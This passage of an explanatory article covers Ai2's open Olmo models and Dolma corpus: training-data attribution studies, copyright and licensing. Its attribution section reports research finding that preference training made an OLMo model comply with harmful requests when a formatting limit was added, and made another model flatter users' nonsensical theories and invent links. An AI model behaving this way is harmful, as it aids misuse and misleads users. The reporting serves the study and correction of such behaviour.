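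Ai2 was later less cautious. In its Olmo 3 announcement, which Willison quotes, it said users could see "not only what the model is doing, but why".

"Glass box" is a fair description of the training data, which anyone can now search, but not of the model, because OLMoTrace does not examine the weights that turn the data into an answer. Farhadi's 2023 hope that people could "explain partly" what happens inside is closer to what the tool offers.

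An experiment on memorization is another reason to be careful with exact matches. In Ai2's *Studying how models learn*, researchers including a team at the Korean university KAIST added new facts to Olmo's training data about every 100 steps, at early, middle and late stages of pretraining. They kept the rest of each batch the same, so they could attribute any change to the added text. The model's confidence in a fact jumped right after it appeared, then faded as training continued on other text.

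When the model was trained on exact repetitions of a fact, it memorized the fact quickly but forgot it faster than when it was trained on paraphrases. So the exact copy that OLMoTrace displays may have contributed less to an answer than several paraphrases that the tool cannot find.

### Estimating which documents mattered

Researchers often use influence functions to find out what caused a model's answer. These estimate how the model's behavior would change if a particular document had counted slightly more in training. Liu and colleagues rejected them for OLMoTrace because they need far too much computing power to run on trillions of tokens.

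The Georgia Tech study of social reasoning got around this by sampling. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) sorted Dolma 3's web pages and PDFs into 576 categories, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and took up to 10,000 documents from each, or 5.68 million in all. They calculated which way training on each document would push the model's weights, and did the same for the questions in four tests. A document scored positively if it would push the weights in the same direction as the questions, and negatively if in the opposite direction.

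Across the 576 categories, scores for SocialIQA, a test about everyday social situations, had a correlation of at most 0.22 with scores for any other test. Scores for the other three, which cover science reasoning, science knowledge and social-science knowledge, had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with each other. So social-science knowledge seems to draw on different text from understanding everyday social situations.

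Customer support writing about literature was the highest-scoring category for SocialIQA. This odd result may reflect poor labels, which were assigned by software. The scores are also averages per document, and the largest category is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, so a category can score highly and still have contributed little to the model overall.

*Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026) tested cause and effect with unlearning, which adjusts a finished model to make it worse at predicting chosen documents and is meant to leave everything else intact. The team made Olmo 3 unlearn the most influential documents in a topic, then compared the damage with the effect of unlearning random documents from the same topic. They made 72 such comparisons for each test.

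| Test | Extra accuracy lost, in percentage points (median) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM (science knowledge) | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge (science reasoning) | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The method worked for social reasoning, but the effect was small. For science reasoning, unlearning the supposedly influential documents did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones. Matlin and colleagues call this "partial causal validation", which seems right. They did not retrain Olmo 3 without the documents, and a model that has unlearned some text may differ from one that was never trained on it.

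The compute required is one reason not to retrain. The study already used the equivalent of about 37,000 hours on an Nvidia H200 chip. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports approximate attribution methods that perform at least as well as standard influence functions and run more than 20 times faster.

### Testing the cause by retraining

Retraining is more practical for post-training, which uses much less data. In preference training, one stage of post-training, a model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better. Ai2 publishes these pairs and checkpoints from before and after this stage.

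Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, published *Probe-Based Data Attribution* in 2026. In it, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri compared these checkpoints for the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The earlier checkpoint refused harmful requests, such as one to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. The later one often complied if the request included a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

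To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri recorded the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a response. They subtracted the numbers for a refusal from those for a harmful answer, then averaged the difference over 150 prompts. They did a similar subtraction for each of the 378,000 training pairs and looked for pairs whose difference was similar to this average.

The highest-ranked pairs included requests for crude or sexual comic stories, where the response marked as better complied and the other refused. These pairs share almost no wording with a lie about a competitor, so an exact-match search would have missed them.

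Xiao and Aranguri then removed the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeated the preference training. On 120 new prompts, the rate of harmful responses fell by 63%. When they instead kept the pairs but swapped which response was labeled better, the rate fell by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics performance. Twenty AI models had written the responses in the dataset, and leaving out responses from the four that contributed most to the problem reduced harmful responses by 84%. These results are much stronger evidence than a text match, because the researchers changed the data and saw the behavior change. However, they don't show what any single pair did, and over a third of the harmful behavior remained after the top 30,000 pairs were removed.

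In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a larger Goodfire team (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict such problems before training. They worked mainly with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 made for Olmo 3. They used software that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can often name, such as refusing or using bold text. If a feature was stronger in preferred responses than in rejected ones, they predicted that training would strengthen it.

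Their predictions for the whole dataset explained 90% of the variation in how much features changed, and their predictions for particular kinds of prompt explained 58%. They measured the changes on prompts from Dolci, so the method may do less well on unfamiliar questions. It still exposed behaviors that few people would think to test for. After training on Dolci, the model became more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. It also praised users for nonsensical physics theories and invented web links when asked about sensitive topics.

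The team had more trouble fixing these behaviors than finding them. Adjusting the training reward to favour refusing harmful requests worked fairly consistently when they retrained four models, including Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B. Of the narrower behaviors, only invented links decreased by a statistically significant amount. Filtering the fan fiction out of the preference data did not stop the model from becoming more willing to write it, and the team found a much larger collection of similar stories in the data for an earlier stage of post-training. They could look there because Ai2 had published that data too. Leon Bergen, one of the researchers, told Ai2 that they could change one part of the process and measure the effect against the official Olmo models, without having to guess which part was responsible.

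Goodfire says in *Predictive Data Debugging* that it is building the techniques into a product, so it has a commercial interest in these results. A less encouraging study of Olmo 3 7B, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), looked at the earlier stage of post-training, in which a model learns from example answers. Many broad behaviors appeared even when the researchers trained the model only on coding examples or only on reasoning examples. Their best guess is that almost any training of this kind makes the model act like an assistant, and that the behaviors result from this rather than from any small group of examples.

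Refusal was the main exception, and it is also where Goodfire's fixes worked best. The researchers trained on only 1% of the data, so full-scale training might give different results. If their guess is right, no one could trace many of a model's habits to a particular source in the post-training data, even when all of it is public.

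## Copyright, licences and the risks of publishing the data

A developer who trains a model on a news article makes a copy of it, and one who publishes the training corpus also distributes the article to everyone who downloads the corpus. US copyright law gives authors separate rights over copying and public distribution, so a court could decide that training on the article was lawful but distributing it was not. Because Ai2 released Dolma publicly, it would have to defend both acts, while a company that keeps its data secret would have to defend only the training.

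Copyright applies automatically to any original work once someone writes it down. In Ai2's *Response to Notice of Inquiry and Request for Comments* (2023), a submission to the US Copyright Office that Farhadi signed, the institute said that "much or most" of its training data was copyrighted. Ai2 could not ask permission because it had no way to identify who wrote five billion documents. It relied mainly on fair use, which permits some uses of copyrighted works without permission.

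### The case for fair use

To decide whether copying is fair use, US courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it someone copied, and the effect on the work's market. Ai2 relied on two cases in which the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, sued Google and the digital library HathiTrust over the scanning of tens of millions of books. The scans went into searchable databases, and users saw at most short snippets. An appeals court ruled that this was fair use, largely because searching a book serves a different purpose from reading it and the results did not replace the book. Ai2 argued that training is similar because the program must copy whole works to learn from them, but the public sees none of the original text during training. Farhadi told the Senate that using copyrighted material in training datasets is "at minimum, fair use."

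This is a reasonable argument for training but a poor one for publishing Dolma. The snippets were too short to replace a book, whereas anyone who downloads Dolma gets nearly the full text of its documents. Ai2 partly recognized this limit, since it framed its argument around training materials "used pre-release."

Ai2 also argued that filtering stops a dataset from replacing the originals, and pointed out that OpenAI kept only about 1% of the raw text it collected for GPT-3. But discarding most pages doesn't change the ones that are kept. A blog post in Dolma has lost its layout and perhaps a few paragraphs, but is otherwise still readable. A better practical defence is that hardly anyone will search 11 terabytes of text to avoid visiting a blog. A publisher that sells training licences to AI companies has more to lose, because a free copy in a public corpus replaces what it sells.

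Farhadi told the senators that the value of training data lies in "its volume and diversity", not in its creative expression. Evidence from a lawsuit against Meta suggests otherwise. According to the Authors Guild, the judge found that books are "especially valuable training data", and Meta wanted them for their quality and structure. Those qualities are hard to separate from how the authors wrote.

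Rights holders also dispute the legal reasoning. The Copyright Alliance (2023), a nonprofit that advocates for copyright protection, answered a similar argument from Anthropic. It said that a new, "transformative" purpose no longer decides a fair use case after the Supreme Court's 2023 Warhol ruling, which concerned a portrait based on another artist's photograph. Ai2's two main precedents predate that ruling.

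### What the courts have decided

Farhadi wanted courts to judge infringement and fair use only by what an AI system produces, not by its training data. The first US appeals court to rule on AI training did not do this. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026), the Third Circuit ruled in September 2026 against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a search engine for lawyers on headnotes from Westlaw, a rival service owned by Thomson Reuters. Headnotes are short summaries of legal points written by Westlaw's editors.

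TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the court treated training as an intermediate step towards a competing product and called the use "minimally transformative at best." Ross would have had a strong defence if only outputs mattered, because its users saw passages from court opinions, which nobody can copyright, and not the headnotes.

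The ruling may not apply broadly. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, though lawyers expect others to test the ruling's reasoning in such cases soon. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance takes the rights holders' view in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Ai2 differs from Ross because it is a nonprofit and does not compete with the newspapers and blogs in Dolma, but it cannot control whether people who download Dolma compete with them.

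Two federal judges in California ruled on generative AI in June 2025. One of them, William Alsup, found that Anthropic could lawfully train on copyrighted books but had wrongly acquired millions of them from pirate websites. Anthropic settled, and the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the company will pay about $3,000 per book for more than 482,000 books.

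The legal risk of publishing a corpus therefore depends on where its text came from as well as how it is used. Dolma's makers took most of their text from public web pages, so this ruling poses less risk to them. The owners of those pages could also usually claim much less money. Fixed damages per work can make such lawsuits ruinous, but US law generally reserves them for works registered with the Copyright Office, and most web pages are not registered.

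In the other case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria found that Meta's training was fair use, but only on the evidence in front of him. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) quotes him as saying that training on protected works without permission will be illegal "in many circumstances." He was most concerned about market dilution. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) describes how he repeatedly asked whether AI-written works could flood the market for the works used in training. This concern is awkward for Ai2 because someone could use Dolma to train a model whose output floods that market.

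The unresolved part of the Meta case, which concerns distribution, is closest to Ai2's situation. Meta downloaded pirated books through BitTorrent, where users upload pieces of a file to each other as they download it. The authors suing Meta say it therefore distributed their books as well as copying them. Meta replies that any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use, according to Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*. AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc* (2026) lists a hearing for February 25, 2027.

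If Meta wins, Ai2 could argue that a lawful training purpose can also excuse sharing the copies. If Meta loses, Ai2 could point out that its sources were not pirate libraries. But Meta uploaded text as a side effect of downloading it, whereas Ai2 published Dolma to give other people the text.

In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, published in May 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that some training is likely to be fair use and some is not. It considered fair use most likely for noncommercial research that does not let a model reproduce the works, and least likely for the use of pirated works to produce competing content. Ai2's purpose is close to the first case, but its models can reproduce some training text, and it lets other people use the corpus commercially. The report is advisory and does not bind courts.

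Dolma also has users outside the United States. Soldaini and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that Israel and Japan allowed training on copyrighted material, though Japan was reconsidering. The same download could therefore be lawful in one country and unlawful in another.

### Does the law punish openness?

Farhadi's third argument is his most convincing. He told the senators that current law discourages transparency, because a developer who opens its work "can create the appearance of a violation." A novelist can search Dolma, find her short story and take it to a lawyer. If a company keeps its corpus secret, she first needs enough evidence to start a lawsuit, and the methods for detecting training text from outside are weak.

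Keeping training data secret does not fully protect a developer. Authors sued Meta and Anthropic even though neither company had published its training data, and once a lawsuit begins, a court can order a company to hand over internal documents. Ai2 knew that much of the text in Dolma was copyrighted and used it deliberately, so Farhadi's wording is too mild when he describes someone discovering that a developer had "inadvertently" used their content. Whether Ai2's use was legal remains uncertain.

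He complained that the law offers developers no safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for anyone who meets set conditions. Websites that host other people's uploads already have one. They can avoid paying damages for a user's infringement if, among other conditions, they remove the material when its owner complains. Ai2 chose Dolma's contents itself, so it could not easily rely on that rule.

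Farhadi did not tell the senators what conditions a new safe harbour should have. Without conditions, a company could copy anything as long as it published a list afterwards, which would be a bad deal for authors. Ai2's submission is closer to a workable proposal because it lists factors that should count in a developer's favour, such as honouring opt-out requests, removing duplicates to reduce memorization, and building a model mainly for research or nonprofit use. These would be sensible conditions for protection, although Ai2 proposed them as additions to the fair use test.

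Disclosure laws have since reduced the advantage of secrecy a little. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of their training content. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including owners' requests to keep their work out of training. Both requirements also apply to developers of free and open-source models. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets and say whether these include copyrighted material.

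Ai2 can meet these duties easily because it has already published far more than a summary. But neither law protects a developer from copyright claims in return for disclosure, so Farhadi's complaint still applies. A summary is also little help to someone who wants to know whether a particular novel is in a corpus.

### How Ai2 tried to reduce the risk

Soldaini and colleagues say that because they were publishing the data, they had to depart from other developers' recipes, for legal and ethical reasons. For example, they left out the book collection Books3. Publishing the data therefore made them more careful, but it also made Dolma less like the secret corpora they wanted to help people study.

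The team write that they used mostly datasets "curated with copyright and licensing in mind." This is true of most of Dolma's sources, but those sources supply only about 16% of its tokens. The research papers are open access, the code comes from projects with permissive licences, the Project Gutenberg books are in the public domain, and Wikipedia has a Creative Commons licence. The other 84% of tokens comes from web pages and Reddit, where nobody checked the licence of each text.

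Soldaini and colleagues admit that no current tool can reliably find copyrighted material in a corpus of this size. They say they also considered that all their sources were public and that other developers were already training on them. These facts don't make the copying lawful, since a web page can be free to read and still protected by copyright, but they suggest that Dolma added little harm, because anyone could already get the same pages from Common Crawl.

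Dolma's creators also offered an online form for requesting removal, and said they would accept a less reproducible corpus where the data could cause someone significant harm. Ai2 can use these requests to leave a document out of the next version, but it cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded. Removing the document's effect on a finished model requires either expensive retraining or imprecise unlearning. Deleting the text from one web address may also miss copies elsewhere in the corpus.

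An author can look for her work in Dolma, use a form to ask Ai2 to remove it, and check whether the next version still contains it. If a company keeps its corpus secret, she has to trust what it tells her about whether her work was removed.

OLMoTrace makes it easier for everyone to search the training data, and its developers warn that it can reveal copyrighted and personal text. An author may welcome that, but someone whose home address was on an obscure web page may not. Dolma's filter for personal information does not look for home addresses, so they can remain in the data.

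OLMoTrace also fits poorly with Ai2's legal argument. In 2023, Ai2 told the Copyright Office that nobody could directly trace how a single piece of training material affected a model, and that its effect on the output was minimal. Two years later, Farhadi told reporters that OLMoTrace simply connected training data to output. The evidence better supports the 2023 claim, but a rights holder's lawyer would probably prefer to quote Farhadi's later statement.

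### From ImpACT to ODC-BY

Ai2 first released Dolma under ImpACT, a family of licences it had written for AI data and models. The licences set different terms for low-, medium- and high-risk releases, and Ai2 classed Dolma as medium risk. On April 15, 2024, Ai2 announced in *Making a switch* that it was moving Dolma to ODC-BY, a standard licence for open databases.

| | ImpACT, medium risk | ODC-BY |
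|---|---|---|
| Contact details required to get the data | Yes | No |
| Sharing the corpus itself | No | Yes, with attribution |
| Sharing a modified corpus or a model trained on it | Yes, with conditions | Yes, with attribution |
| Limits on what people may use it for | Yes, and they apply to later users too | No |
| Public report on each derivative | Yes, before release | No |

The reports were short forms about what someone had made from the data, and Ai2 relied on people to fill them in honestly. If someone broke the use restrictions and did not correct the violation within 30 days, Ai2 could name them publicly.

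When Dolma came out, some critics said its licence had too many clauses for it to count as open source, according to The Decoder's *AI2 releases Dolma, the largest open-source dataset for LLMs*. Ai2 later changed the licence, citing feedback from researchers who were using Dolma in ways it had not expected. Some were training multilingual models, and others were trying to predict what data closed models had learned from. Ai2 said such work needed a more flexible licence, and did not mention the criticism that Dolma was not open source.

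That is a good reason, and the old restrictions may not have achieved much. Ai2 had already told the Copyright Office that there was "no clear or agreed method to enforce" them. But anyone can now repost Dolma, which makes removing a document even harder, and Ai2 no longer collects the contact details it could have used to tell people about a removal.

The licence change in April 2024 also weakened Ai2's position under its own proposed test for fair use. Less than six months earlier, Ai2 had argued that releasing data under a responsible AI licence, with enforceable limits on illegal and unethical uses, should count in a developer's favour, as should distributing data in a form that only software can read. Dolma no longer has such a licence, and it is plain text.

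Neither licence could solve the copyright problem, because Ai2 can only license rights that it holds. ODC-BY covers rights in the database as a collection. If Dolma contains a newspaper article, a company that downloads the corpus has Ai2's permission to use the collection but not the newspaper's permission to use the article.

This distinction is easy to miss. The Open Source Initiative maintains the best-known definition of open-source software. In a discussion on its forum, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, one participant cited the new licence and thought Olmo likely met the group's definition of open-source AI. But Ai2 did not check the licence of every page in C4, the older web collection it added to Dolma, so Dolma may well not follow the terms of some of that text.

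The Dolma team filtered the corpus's computer code to remove repeated text at the top of files, including licence statements. The widely used MIT licence lets anyone copy software if they keep its copyright notice. Dolma does not meet that condition unless the notices remain elsewhere in the data. Ai2 could reply that fair use requires no licence, but it would then depend on fair use even for code whose owners had agreed to share it.

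### Training on text with permission

Ai2 could avoid much of this by using only text that is in the public domain or openly licensed. In its 2023 submission it called this "untenable", citing research that found only 228 billion tokens of such text, less than a tenth of Dolma. Ai2 wrongly described all of it as "non-copyrighted". Only about 31 billion of those tokens were in the public domain, and the rest was mostly copyrighted text whose owners had licensed it for reuse.

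In *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Lester and colleagues showed that Ai2 had been too pessimistic. They collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text and trained two seven-billion-parameter models on it, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar computing power.

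Llama 2 came out in July 2023, three months before Ai2's submission. So licensed text was enough to match a leading open-weight model of that time, at least at the smaller size, but not the best models of 2025, whose developers used far more text. Ai2 was right that less data means a less capable model, but a model can be useful for research without being the best available.

A licensed corpus still carries legal risk, because people sometimes attach open licences to text they do not own. It would also be less useful for some of the research Farhadi wanted, such as studying how models learn false claims from ordinary web pages, because few of those pages have open licences.

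FlexOlmo, which Ai2 introduced in July 2025, lets data owners help train a model without handing over their data. Each owner starts with a copy of a shared public model, trains an extra module, called an expert, on its own computers, and contributes only the module. In Ai2's experiments, the combined model performed significantly better than the public model alone.

An owner who changes its mind can have its module removed. Farhadi said this is possible without "any major damage" to the finished model while people are using it. This is much better than Dolma's removal form, which cannot change a model already trained. But it works only if whoever runs the model removes the module, and people who have already downloaded the module can keep using it. It also doesn't help a blogger whose posts are in the public model's training data.

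FlexOlmo protects data owners by keeping their data private, so outsiders cannot search it for test questions, false claims or biased text. A hospital may have good reasons to want that privacy, but a model trained partly on secret data is not fully open by the standard Farhadi gave the Senate.
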